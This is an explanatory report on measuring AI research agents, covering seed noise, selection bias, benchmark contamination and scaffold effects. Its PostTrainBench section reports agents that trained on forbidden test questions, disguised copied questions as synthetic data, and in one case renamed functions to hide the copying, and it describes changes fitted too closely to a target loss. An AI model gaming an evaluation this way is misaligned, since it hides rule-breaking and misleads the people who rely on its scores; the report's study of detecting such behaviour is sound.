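*AutoScientists* uses the term "champion pollution" for a lucky result becoming the version that every later change has to beat. In that system, a change that gains more than two standard deviations of a single run replaces the champion immediately. A change with a smaller gain has to beat the champion's score again with a second seed, but this filters out fewer useless changes than it seems to. If the champion's score comes from one run and a change has no effect, the champion's score and the change's two scores all come from the same distribution, so the champion's is the worst of the three one time in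 three. At least a third of useless changes would therefore pass at first. Fewer would pass later, once the champion's own score was lucky, but real improvements would also be less likely to pass. Running the champion again alongside every serious challenger removes much of this problem.

Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite during the search do not necessarily lead to better results. Hu and Tang compared several such rules with simply keeping the best-scoring rewrite. A rule that chose the rewrite on half of the questions and confirmed it on the other half gave final results that were 1.6 points worse on average, with a standard error of 1.2. A conventional significance test rejected too many real gains, which lowered the final results by 7.4 and 12.3 points in two settings. An agent may therefore do well to follow weak evidence while it searches, as long as nobody uses the same evidence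 to report how much it gained.

### The eight-run rule

Prime Intellect's rule for the optimizer track requires a record to have an eight-run mean below 3.27859, instead of just below 3.28. A recipe with a true mean of 3.28 would meet that stricter threshold by luck about one time in a thousand.

We can estimate the noise of a single run from these figures. In a normal distribution, one result in a thousand is at least 3.09 standard errors below the true mean. The margin is 3.28 − 3.27859 = 0.00141, so the standard error of the eight-run mean must be about 0.00141/3.09 = 0.00046. Averaging eight runs divides the noise by √8, so one run has a standard deviation of about 0.0013.

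If each of 700 useless changes were run only once, noise of that size would make the best one appear to lower the loss by about 0.004. That is nearly three times the margin for a record, so an agent that relied on single runs would often report false records.

The odds of one in a thousand apply to one recipe that the agent chose before the test. Suppose an agent submits 100 recipes whose true mean loss is exactly 3.28. The chance that at least one passes is

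1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%

With 700 such recipes, the chance is about 50%. But false records of this kind are small, because a recipe with a true mean of 3.2805, only slightly worse than the target, would pass about once in 70,000 attempts. Luck in the final test could therefore shorten a record by a few steps, but it could not explain the 564 steps that Fable 5 saved.

The rule also rejects real improvements. A recipe with a true mean of 3.2785 beats the target but would fail more than four times in ten. A recipe needs a true mean of about 3.2780 to pass nine times in ten. This is partly why weak agents lost ground when they discarded every gain that could not pass on its own.

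Fixing the eight seeds prevents an agent from repeating the test until it gets lucky seeds. But if the agent has already used those eight to choose between recipes, it may have picked a recipe that happens to suit them. To measure the true gain, an outside evaluator should use eight different seeds.

### What shared seeds can and cannot do

Detecting a small gain takes many runs. If the loss has a standard deviation of 0.0013 between runs, an agent needs about 54 runs with a change and 54 without it to show a 0.0005 improvement at two standard errors. Few agents can do that many runs for every idea.

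Training both versions on the same seed reduces the cost, because much of the luck affects both equally and disappears from the difference. The variance of the difference is

2σ² × (1 − ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the two versions' results on a shared seed. If ρ were 0.9, the comparison above would need about 6 pairs of runs instead of 54. Prime Intellect found that several models rebuilt their screening around shared seeds after they measured how little the loss varied when only the GPU calculations differed.

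The method works less well for changes that alter how the training job uses random numbers, such as a new way of setting the initial weights. It also shows only that a change helps on the seeds used, so a candidate that passes still needs testing on new seeds.

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) compares two ways of searching for reinforcement learning reward functions, and their ranking reversed when the finalists were rescored on new seeds. One method was random search, and the other was CMA-ES, which moves its search towards candidates that have scored well. During the search, each candidate was scored on three seeds per task. The best CMA-ES candidate scored 0.707 and the best random search candidate 0.610. The researchers then scored three finalists from each method on ten fresh seeds per task. All three from CMA-ES fell, by 0.096 to 0.179, and all three from random search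 rose, by 0.022 to 0.108. The best random search finalist now scored 0.632, and the best CMA-ES finalist 0.596.

The fall fits the winner's curse, but the rise does not, because random search also selected its finalists by score. The researchers suggest that the new seeds may have suited different candidates. Either way, three seeds were too few to decide which search method was better.

### Reusing the same test questions

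Repeating training with different seeds averages out the luck of the seed, but not the luck of which questions are in the validation set. If those questions happen to favour one version, that version will have an advantage in every repeat. Any loop that selects versions hundreds of times using the same questions gradually adapts to them.

Hu and Tang measured this in a study whose hypotheses and design they fixed before the first run. Two small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for sorting questions, sorting bank customers' requests or solving school mathematics problems. The loop chose among the instructions by their scores on 16, 64 or 256 questions, and the researchers also scored the chosen instructions on 600 others. The loop's final score was 13 to 20 points above the accuracy on those 600 when it used 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points above when it used 256.

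The effect is strongest when little real improvement is left to find. Hu and Tang started a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, from instructions that already worked well. With 16 questions, the reported gains averaged 12.5 points on one task and 14.1 on another, but the real changes were −2.2 and 0.0. An agent that starts from a well-tuned speedrun recipe is in a similar position, but the distortion is probably smaller because its validation text is much larger than 16 questions.

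A small set of unused questions can correct the average error. Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions on 64 questions not used in the search. This took a tenth as many evaluations as the search and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. The remaining error was as large as many of the gains, so reliably measuring an improvement of a few points takes several hundred questions.

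### Luck in whole runs

A gain from a lucky seed disappears in re-validation, when someone retrains the final recipe with fresh runs. But luck in the agent's path can lead to a recipe that really is better, and re-validation will confirm that gain. It is still a mistake to treat such a recipe as typical of what the model can do.

In the August experiment, two runs of the same model and scaffold were about 54 steps apart after 24 hours, when Prime Intellect usually chose the best of at least three to continue. If this is the mean difference and the results follow a normal distribution, the standard deviation is

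54 × √π / 2 ≈ 48 steps

The best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations, or about 40 steps, better than the mean. A model's published score after a day is therefore likely to be better than its average run by about that much.

When every model has three runs, the bonus from scoring each model by its best run is the same for all and largely cancels out of the ranking. A model with more runs would get a larger bonus. The best of six runs is about 61 steps better than the average run, which would give a model with six runs an advantage of about 20 steps over an equally good model with three.

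The random variation remains. A best-of-three score has a standard deviation of about 36 steps, and the difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of about 51. Two models' scores after a day therefore have to differ by about 100 steps to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

| Comparison after 24 hours | Gap in steps | Larger than 100? |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Opus 5 | 35 | No |
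| Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 55 | No |
| Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 90 | No |
| Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 | 110 | Yes |
| Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 115 | Yes |
| Kimi K3 (Prime Intellect's scaffold) and GPT-5.5 | 109 | Yes |

The data support ranking the models in broad groups. Fable 5 and Opus 5 are clearly ahead of the middle of the table, and the middle is ahead of the weakest models, but the order of models next to each other in the table means little. The calculation assumes that every model's results vary equally. Weak models' results probably vary less, because many of their runs end close to the baseline, so some smaller gaps near the bottom may also be real.

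Only one run per model continued for several days, so the spread between runs at that stage is unknown. If the spread was still 48 steps, Fable 5's final lead of 194 steps over Opus 5 would be too large to attribute to chance, although Fable 5 also had three times as long. The 10-step difference between Opus 5 and Kimi K3 would be too small to distinguish from chance.

The spread also depends on how the budget is measured. Runs of the same model were 54 steps apart after 24 hours, 43 after 100 experiments, and 40 after 300,000 output tokens. Some of the 24-hour spread may come from differences in how much work each agent did in that time.

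A smaller version of the same problem arises when an agent judges an idea by one program. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had agents write several independent programs for each fixed idea, then tested them on 31 classification tasks. The selected programs scored about 0.4 percentage points higher than new programs for the same ideas, a difference due to the particular code. The difference also depends heavily on a few tasks. In one comparison limited to programs that followed the idea faithfully, removing a single task reduced it from 0.33 points to 0.01. Showing that an agent has found a good method therefore requires a fresh implementation, which is unnecessary if the claim is only that the program is good.

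### METR's second measurement of six runs

METR's work on the wall-clock speedrun shows how much of a real improvement curve can disappear when solutions are retrained. METR let its agents score their solutions as often as they liked, and told them to explore with a few training runs and confirm promising solutions with eight. After each agent's run ended, METR took every solution reported as progress, plus the three best intermediate solutions from every $500 of spending, and retrained each one more than 40 times.

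The recorded curves generally overstated progress. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared, while part of the better models' gains remained. METR lists the main changes made by Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with the apparent speed-up from each change based on the agents' intermediate scores.

| | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the main changes, from intermediate scores | 1.9–2.1% | 1.6–1.7% |
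| Whole solution after METR's repeats | about 1.5% | about 1% |
| Main changes the maintainer would merge | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

About a quarter of the apparent gain disappeared for Opus 4.8 and nearly 40% for GPT-5.5. METR attributes the overstatement in the curves to noise, but noise may not explain the whole difference, because changes can also overlap and together save less than the sum of what each saves alone. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its solution, which gave it many chances to get a lucky score.

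More than 40 repeats reduce the noise to less than a sixth of that in a single run. METR still takes the best re-measured solution at each level of spending, so some bias remains, but far too little to restore the lost gains.

A change's gain can also hold up in repeated runs and still be of little use. The speedrun's maintainer judged about 70% of the two models' changes fit to merge, but those changes accounted for less than 70% of the speed-up, because some of the larger gains came from changes fitted too closely to the target loss. These included GPT-5.5's late freezing of part of the network and a change by Opus 4.8 that let training continue until the model first reached the target, each of which gave a gain of about 0.5%.

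The maintainer rated three changes as good optimizations. GPT-5.5 found from its logs where time was being lost and rewrote the code that loads training text, which saved 0.4%. It also averaged the output layer's weights over recent steps for the final loss check, which saved 0.5%. Opus 4.8 shortened the training schedule and gave a larger share of it to the final stage, which saved 0.6% to 0.8%. But the maintainer described the agents' changes overall as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

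### A 52% improvement in one of four projects

METR also points out that reports of AI contributions to research are biased towards successes. Outside readers rarely know how many projects a team tried, so they can't correct for this bias. *Deep Researcher Agent* (Zhang, 2026) gives more information than most reports and serves as an example of how to read such a claim.

Zhang ran agents based on Claude Sonnet on four deep-learning projects for more than 30 days, and the agents completed over 500 experiment cycles in total. The headline result is a 52% improvement over the baseline in one project after more than 200 experiments, with most of the gain coming in the first 50. One line of the introduction links this figure to all four projects, but the results show that it is the best result of the four.

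The evidence that the system can keep working is fairly good, since it ran on four projects and four servers. A short trial before each job caught errors in 18% of planned experiments, and the agent's memory stayed within its limit all month. However, people gave new instructions every three to five days, mainly for large changes of direction such as a different family of models.

The evidence for the 52% is much weaker. Zhang does not name the metric or give results for the other three projects, and reports no second run of the winning project, no retraining with fresh seeds and no score on a held-out test set. If the other three had not improved, the average improvement across all four would have been 13%. The percentage is also ambiguous, since it could describe accuracy rising from 50% to 76% or an error rate falling from 10% to 4.8%.

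Noise alone probably did not produce the result. The best of 200 useless experiments looks about 2.7 standard deviations better than it is, so a false gain of 52% would require a standard deviation of about 19% of the baseline. Few training metrics vary that much. A weak baseline is a more likely explanation, because any competent search would easily find large gains over it. The claim is therefore reasonable evidence that the agent improved something, but it doesn't show how much the same system would improve another project.

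### A procedure for running and reporting a test

Two studies show that even small teams can run proper checks. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) adds an audit to a research loop for aerospace control problems. The audit measures the seed noise for each problem, retrains the best candidate with fresh seeds and then tests its edits one by one. Shin (2026), an economist, had agents search for better ways to combine forecasts, logged the whole search and used a separate data set only after the search had ended. A procedure for AI research runs can combine these steps with the calculations above.

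1. Fix the rule before the run starts. It should give the score, the budget, the number of runs and the margin for success. The margin has to allow for the number of attempts. To keep the chance of a false record at 1% over 100 attempts, each test needs odds of one in 10,000, which would raise Prime Intellect's margin from 0.0014 to 0.0017. Hu and Tang's study shows why the rule should come first. Their early runs, with three seeds, suggested that the loop made the model worse at one task, but the effect did not reappear in the planned study with eight new seeds.

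2. Measure the noise on the hardware that the agent will use. Twenty repeats of the baseline give its standard deviation to within about 16%. Repeat this for the final recipe, which may be noisier than the baseline.

3. Let the agent screen ideas on shared seeds. It can follow promising results without strict proof, but the log should record how many runs support each one.

4. Confirm the final recipe on fresh seeds that the agent has never used, and train the baseline alongside it on the same machines. Report only the gain from these runs, even if it is smaller than the one in the log.

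5. Keep a test set outside the agent's reach and use it once, after the search. If the result is disappointing and the agent continues, the next result needs a new test set.

6. Remove the edits one at a time and retrain. This finds changes that entered the recipe by luck, but it is a further round of selection, so the shortened recipe needs its own confirmation.

7. Repeat the whole run. With a standard deviation of 48 steps, distinguishing two models whose true averages differ by 50 steps takes about eight runs of each. On Prime Intellect's hardware, 16 runs of 24 hours would use about 3,100 GPU-hours. An evaluator who can afford only three runs should limit the conclusion to large differences.

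8. Report every run, including those that crashed or gained nothing, with the average and the spread. The best of three is a fair figure for a laboratory that would itself start three runs and continue the best, provided the report charges it for all three. A team with several projects should likewise list them all and give the result of each.

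## Benchmark contamination and how to guard against it

Retraining a model with the same recipe on fresh seeds can show that a gain is real, but not where it came from, because a solution the agent copied from a public record will also pass every rerun. Contamination means that the agent has access to answers the test assumes it lacks, and it can happen in four ways.

| How the answer gets in | Effect on the score | Typical sign | Main defence | Cost of the defence |
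|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's training data contained the solution | Higher scores on older public tasks | The model recalls details that the task never mentions | Tasks published after the model's training data ends | Tasks stay new only until the next model |
| The agent finds the solution online during the run | Higher scores on any task with a public answer | Searches and downloads in the log | No internet access | The agent also loses papers and documentation |
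| The developer trained the model on the task | Higher scores on that task, and perhaps on similar ones | A much lower score on a new task of the same kind | A private task | Someone has to write and test it |
| The agent trains its product on the test questions | A higher score for the product, with little or no gain in ability | Test questions in the training files | An audit of the training data, or hidden questions | Labour, and mistakes by the auditor |

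### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented case of solutions in the training data is SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software issues on which the Darwin Gödel Machine's score rose from 20% to 50%. Each issue and its human-written fix come from a public Python project. The model receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI published the set in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the reasons for stopping.

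Software engineers reviewed 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required a particular function name that the issue never mentioned, and others checked features that the issue didn't describe. These flawed problems make up 16% of the whole benchmark, well above the 5–10% error rate that the research organisation Epoch AI had estimated earlier. Epoch AI's results page for the benchmark now carries the label "Flawed".

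OpenAI first noticed contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the issue did not explicitly specify. The model's reasoning shows that it had memorized roughly which version of Django, a web framework, introduced this parameter.

To find out how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every problem, with up to 15 turns for each. Because GPT-5 knew the correct fix, a second model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not given the answer away. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the human fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. In one case Gemini needed only the task's ID. This method can prove that a model has seen a solution, but a model that fails to recite one may still have learned from it.

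The two problems make each other worse. When a test requires a name that the issue never mentions, a model can pass only by guessing the name or remembering it. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 95.0% by June 2026, which leaves 25 failures. Even if all 25 were among the 82 flawed problems, the model passed the other 57. Some of those may have been very hard rather than impossible, and a strong model can often guess a project's naming habits. Even so, the rise from about 81% in February to 95% in June is poor evidence of how much models improved at writing software.

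Contamination is less of a problem for the Darwin Gödel Machine's result, because the original and improved agents used the same underlying model, so any fixes it had memorized were available to both. Some of the 30-point gain could still come from contamination if the improved scaffold made it easier for the model to use those fixes.

OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro. The same questioning found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

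### Testing for memory without the training data

Chan and colleagues built OpenAI's MLE-bench from 75 past machine-learning competitions on the website Kaggle, and checked in two ways whether GPT-4o had memorised solutions. A model gives high probabilities to text it has seen before, so they measured the probabilities GPT-4o gave to each competition's web page and most popular discussion posts. GPT-4o did no better on the competitions whose text it gave the highest probabilities. They also rewrote the descriptions to hide which competition each task came from, and GPT-4o's scores stayed about the same.

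These checks make it unlikely that memorisation explains GPT-4o's results, but they don't rule it out for newer models. GPT-4o won few medals, so it had few successes that memorisation could explain. The rewriting also left the data unchanged, and a model that has memorised more might recognise a competition from its data files.

Researchers have also built general detectors, which typically compare how a model handles a benchmark with how it handles similar text that it can't have seen. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, a model was trained on text that included test questions, then on clean text. After another 25 billion tokens, the inflation in its score could fall almost to zero, but later training without any test questions brought it back. An evaluator should therefore check the finished model. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers,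 raised scores only on the contaminated tests, while reinforcement learning also raised scores on similar tests that the model had never seen. A good score on a similar test therefore does not fully rule out contamination.

Contamination detectors are less reliable on commercial models, which are the ones that matter most. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) found that the detectors' signals become less stable and harder to interpret on these models. It also found that one method still works on a set as small as a typical benchmark, provided there are comparable questions that the model has definitely not seen. The study concludes that a record of the training data is the most reliable evidence.

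*Uncovering the Tells* (2026) shows how hard it is to detect contamination without such a record. It audited five leading models, using data sets published after 2025 as the clean comparison. Some developers had not disclosed when their training data ended, so their models may have been trained on the comparison sets too, which would hide contamination. MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions from 2021, scored no higher for contamination than the comparison sets on any of the five models. This result doesn't rule out training on MMLU, because the models now answer its questions almost perfectly, which leaves the detector little to measure.

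### When agents receive the answer and still fail

A model may have seen a solution and still be unable to use it. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, measured how well agents could reproduce known improvements to the nanoGPT speedrun. In each of 19 tasks, the agent started from one record and tried to match the next. It received either no hint or some combination of pseudocode (an outline of the program in plain steps), a description in words and a short paper about the change. The score is

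share recovered = (starting time − agent's time) / (starting time − next record's time)

If the starting script takes 200 seconds and the next record 180, an agent that reaches 190 has recovered half of the speed-up.

Zhao and colleagues tested o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in five search scaffolds. Without hints, none recovered more than 20% on average. o3-mini did best, recovering 46% with all three hints and 40% to 43% with pseudocode alone. DeepSeek-R1 often did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it attempted complex changes and introduced bugs.

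One record used FlexAttention, a software module that may have appeared after the training data of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 ended. When given its documentation, o3-mini recovered 6% of the speed-up, down from 10%, and DeepSeek-R1 recovered 7%, down from 9%. In another test, o3-mini had to start each record from its own code for the previous one. It recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, 20% of the second and none of the third.

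Zhao and colleagues warn that many of these records may have been in the models' training data. This matters little for their conclusion, because contamination normally raises scores and these scores were low. A high score from a 2026 model would be much harder to interpret, because the records date from 2024 and 2025 and were probably in its training data.

Newer models have made progress on the speedrun in harder conditions, where no hint describes the next step. In *Progress over Points*, Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025) started from the record as of August 2025, so no public script contained a better solution. Their system used o3 to produce about 900 programs, and the best cut the time from 175.2 seconds to 172.68. In shorter searches, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 173.28 seconds, GPT-5 174.48 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 174.78. Because o3's time is the best of about 900 programs, part of the 2.5-second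 gain may be luck. Fable 5 later closed 81.7% of the gap on the optimizer track, but this is not comparable with o3-mini's 46% because the task, budget and starting point all differ.

An evaluator can also give every agent the known solution and ask for something better. In *DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, 2026), the agent receives a research paper with its code and data and has to beat the published result, so remembering the paper is no advantage. GPT-5 succeeded in 49.0% of its 12-hour runs when it used a scaffold that searched many solutions. But the 48 papers date from 2024 onwards, so the agent may know a later paper that improved on one of them. The target is also the number in the paper, not a fresh measurement, so some successes may be due to noise.

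### Comparing tasks from before and after the cutoff

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. If a model has memorised solutions, it should do better on tasks published before that date than on later ones. But later tasks may also be harder, so the evaluator needs a second model whose cutoff precedes both groups. Since the second model can't have been trained on either set of solutions, the change in its score between the two groups estimates how much harder the later tasks are.

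In this invented example, both models attempt 100 tasks from each period without internet access.

| | Tasks published before the newer model's cutoff | Tasks published after it | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer model | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Older model, with a cutoff before both groups | 45% | 37% | 8 points |

The older model's score drops by 8 points, so without contamination the newer model should score about 58% on the earlier tasks. It scores 70%, which is 12 points higher. To gain that much, it would have to have memorized solutions to 12/42 of the earlier tasks, or about 29%, if memorizing a solution always led to success, and more if it helped only sometimes.

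Chance could also explain the 12 points. If all the results are independent, the standard error is

√((0.70 × 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.55 + 0.37 × 0.63) / 100) ≈ 0.097

or 9.7 points. With 400 tasks in each group, the error would fall to 4.8 points, and a 12-point difference would be hard to attribute to chance. The real error is usually somewhat smaller, because both models tend to fail on the same tasks. Even so, the comparison needs hundreds of tasks. AutoLab has 36 and the nanoGPT speedrun is a single task, so the method suits collections of software issues better than research runs.

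The calculation also assumes that harder tasks lower both models' scores by the same number of points. If they lower both scores by the same proportion instead, the newer model should score 50 × 45/37, or about 61%, on the earlier tasks, and only 9 points remain unexplained.

A large, statistically clear difference would show that the newer model had some advantage on the earlier tasks, but not that it had memorised their solutions. The newer model may know the software libraries and methods of that period better, which would help anyone doing the work. The difference also wouldn't show which tasks were contaminated. If the newer model saw some of the later tasks during final training, its score would drop too little on them, and the comparison would understate contamination.

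*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) avoids most of these difficulties by contaminating a model deliberately. The researchers continued training a small model on ordinary text mixed with benchmark questions, and trained a matching copy without the questions. For each model, they measured the gap between its score on the added questions and its score on questions neither model had seen. They repeated the experiment with five pairs of seeds. Because the two models differ only in the added questions, the researchers can attribute a difference between their gaps to contamination, whereas two commercial models from different years differ in many other ways.

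### Answers the agent finds during the run

Using recent tasks doesn't protect against contamination if the agent can look up the answers. In software benchmarks, the answer may even be on the agent's machine, because a project's git history includes the later fix. Epoch AI therefore runs SWE-bench Verified without network access and deletes all history after the date of the issue. It also leaves out 16 of the 500 problems, which don't run reliably on its systems, in some cases because their tests need the internet.

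Cutting off the internet hampers an agent more on research tasks, because reading papers is part of the work. *ResearchGym* blocked only pages about the original papers, so the agent could read other work, but this kind of block can miss copies and summaries. Prime Intellect ran its two speedrun experiments with and without access to public submissions. An evaluator could also provide an offline library of papers and documentation published up to a fixed date. This takes more preparation, but it gives the agent roughly what a researcher could have read at that time.

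If the agent has internet access, the log shows which pages it opened but not whether they affected the result. *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (2026) suggests testing this by adding a correct piece of information to some runs and a matched false one to others. If the score rises only with the correct version, the agent's success depended on that information. The method can't detect what the model already knew from training, because that knowledge is present in every run.

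### Developers who train on the task

A developer can also have a model practise a task many times and reward its best attempts. Research tasks with an automatic score suit this kind of training, and some projects now produce them in bulk. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a system that generates tasks in which an agent must train a language model. Records of the agents' attempts then serve as training data, so the skill becomes part of the model instead of the scaffold.

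Practice of this kind can produce real ability. It becomes contamination when the practice tasks include the test, or resemble it so closely that the model learns tricks that work only on that test. Outsiders usually can't tell which has happened, and METR could not rule out such practice on the speedrun.

A practical way to check for contamination is to test the model on a new task that needs the same skills. Researchers did this for GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, by writing a close copy called GSM1k. Some models' accuracy dropped by up to 8% on the copy, according to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026). For the speedrun, an evaluator could change the model size, the training text and the target loss, and keep the new version private. The public history of human records would not apply to the new version, so the evaluator would also have to find out how well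 people do on it. Sending a private task to a commercial model also reveals the task to the developer, so the evaluator needs the developer's agreement not to train on it.

### Agents that train on the test questions

When an agent's task is to produce a model, that model can be contaminated even if the agent isn't. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a base model, which can continue a text but has not learned to follow instructions, and ten hours on one H100 GPU to improve its score on a chosen test. The study used four base models and seven tests, covering mathematics, science, programming, function calling (writing correct commands for other software), creative writing and health advice. The agents had internet access but no starter code or training data. They could use any method except training on test questions, altering the evaluation or submitting a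 different model.

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average, 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for their developers' own instruction-tuned versions. Part of the gain came from teaching the models to answer in the right format. Giving the base models a few worked examples in the prompt raised their average to 18.1% without any training. Agents did best on function calling, where GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own version. But Google's version has to handle many kinds of request, while the agent trained its model for a single test.

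Scores had risen considerably by November, when *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported results for newer agents on one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B.

| Agent's model | Average score on Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|
| Developer's own version | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | 30.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 30.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.5% |
| Grok 4.5 | 19.9% |
| Untrained base model | 4.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol closed 79% of the gap between the base model and the developer's version. Opus 4.6 had closed 36% in March, though that was an average over all four base models. GPT-5.6 Sol beat the developer's version on function calling, 93.5% to 84.0%, but scored 13.6% on creative writing, where the developer's version scored 49.2%.

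Rank and colleagues used a language model to audit the agents' code and training data. In the later group, the audit flagged 23 instances of contamination across five agents. Some agents loaded the test questions directly as training data. Others copied questions into data labelled as synthetic, or wrote new examples to match the questions their model had failed. In one case, Opus 4.6 renamed functions in copied problems, which made the copying harder to see.

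Some violations may have been accidental. One agent used a public data set that contained problems derived from the test. The function-calling test stores its questions in a section labelled "train", and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often did not recognise them as test questions. A clear warning in the instructions may prevent such mistakes, but it may not stop deliberate copying, because the agents that copied questions usually knew the rule.

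Opus 4.6 received 12 of the 23 flags, in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to break the rules. The evidence for this is thin, because Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6% and received no flags.

When the audit finds a violation, the run receives the base model's score. This removes the benefit of cheating, but the average no longer measures skill alone. Opus 4.6 averaged 24.7% over 12 runs on HumanEval, a programming test, and eight of its flags were on that test. If each flag was for a separate run and those eight runs received the average base score of 12.8%, the other four averaged about 48%. An evaluator who wants to know what the agent can do should repeat the flagged runs and report the number of violations separately. At the prices Rank and colleagues give, one more run with Opus 4.6 would cost around $55.

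Auditors also need to decide what counts as proof of a violation. *MMPostTrainBench* (2026), a similar benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, records separately whether forbidden material was available, whether the agent opened it, and whether the agent used it. Its reported audit covers only one of the three runs on each test, so it could miss violations in the other two.

Comparing texts automatically takes less effort. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), a program searches the proposed training data for exact copies of test questions and for near-copies that share most of their eight-word sequences. It blocks the data if exact matches reach 10% or near-copies reach 20%. Those limits would let a small amount of copying through, and comparing wording can't catch a question the agent has thoroughly rewritten. Scoring the finished model on a second,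 unpublished test of the same skill would catch more and require no further training.

### When it is fair to use published ideas

When an evaluation is meant to support a claim about useful work, it is unfair to stop agents from reading papers and copying public code, since people who set speedrun records do both. A laboratory that wants to train models faster gains as much from a published idea as from a new one. Claude Code found Contra-Muon among the public submissions in May, and the resulting recipe still needed fewer steps. A test without internet access would have missed this ability to find and use published work.

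A claim that an agent discovered an idea needs a separate check, because a copied idea is no evidence that the agent could have found it. Removing internet access doesn't rule out copying, since the model may have learned the idea in training. An expert also has to search the literature for earlier versions of the winning method. Finding none is only moderate evidence of discovery, because an idea can appear under another name or in an obscure piece of code.

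A fair comparison with past human progress gives the agent access to everything published before the starting date and nothing published after it. An evaluator can enforce this for web pages but not for what the model learned in training, so an older starting date works only for models whose training data ends by then.

In a self-improvement loop, an agent that only applies published ideas would run out of them unless people or other agents kept adding more, so its later gains would probably shrink.

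## How much of the result comes from the scaffold

A research score depends on both the model and the scaffold. In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, the model GLM-5 won medals in 35% of a set of machine-learning competitions with one scaffold and in 82% with another. An evaluator has to know what the scaffold contributed before crediting a result to the model. The best evidence comes from comparisons that change the scaffold and keep the model, hardware and time the same.

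### The parts of a scaffold

| Part | What it does in a run of several days | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Set the goal, the rules and the conditions for stopping | The agent stops after its first success |
| Tools | Let the agent edit files, run code, manage long jobs and check the time left | The agent writes code without seeing it run |
| Memory | Keeps plans, results and failed ideas after context compression | The agent repeats finished work |
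| Search procedure | Determines which earlier version the agent builds on next | The agent keeps refining a poor idea |
| Helper agents | Do side tasks or try several ideas at once | One agent does everything in turn |
| Restart rules | Detect a stopped or stuck agent and start it again | The GPUs stand idle |

The search procedure can follow one line of work, always continuing from the latest accepted version, as autoresearch does. A tree search keeps several versions and chooses which to extend. A population search keeps many, chooses which to build on partly at random, and sometimes combines two of them.

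A scaffold's tools can change how an agent works. Prime Agent, Prime Intellect's own scaffold, keeps one Python session open, so the agent can reuse functions it wrote much earlier. In the August speedrun, Kimi K3 used this session to build tools that created variants of the training script, launched them and compared their loss curves. It also simulated the step in Muon that evens out the strength of an update. The standard settings left strengths between 0.68 and 1.13, and the agent found settings that kept them between 0.999 and 1.001. But the loss in real training was 0.002 higher with the new settings, so the agent rejected them.

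Restart rules are easy to overlook because they often change during a run. Prime Intellect adjusted its rules during the August runs and saw no major effect, although some models reacted differently to errors and restarts.

### Letting the agent run its own code

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* tests these parts one at a time on competitions from MLE-bench. The agent has up to six hours to produce one solution. In one version, the model receives a description of the data and writes a complete program in a single reply. If the program crashes, the model sees the error message and tries again. In the other version, the model works in a coding tool, where it can inspect the data, run code and fix mistakes as it goes.

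The coding tool made a bigger difference than any other part studied. It greatly improved the results of GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, and it helped even the much weaker Gemma 4.

Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) found a smaller effect in *AIRA2*. Their system runs a population search on eight GPUs for up to 72 hours. They measured its percentile, the share of human competitors it would have beaten. Replacing the interactive agents with single replies lowered the percentile by 5.5 points after 3 hours, 3.2 after 24 and 2.3 after 72. The single-reply version probably nearly caught up because it still passed each attempt's output and errors to later attempts. It needed another round of the outer program to fix a bug that an interactive agent could fix immediately.

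### One line, a tree or a population

In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) separated an agent's search procedure from its operators, the fixed kinds of edit it can make, such as drafting a solution or improving an old one. They varied both on MLE-bench Lite, a set of 22 easier competitions, and the best pairing raised the medal rate from 39.6% to 47.7%. But *ScienceFlow* (2026) notes that advanced search procedures brought only marginal gains with the operators of AIDE, an earlier tree-search agent, so better search helped little until the operators also improved.

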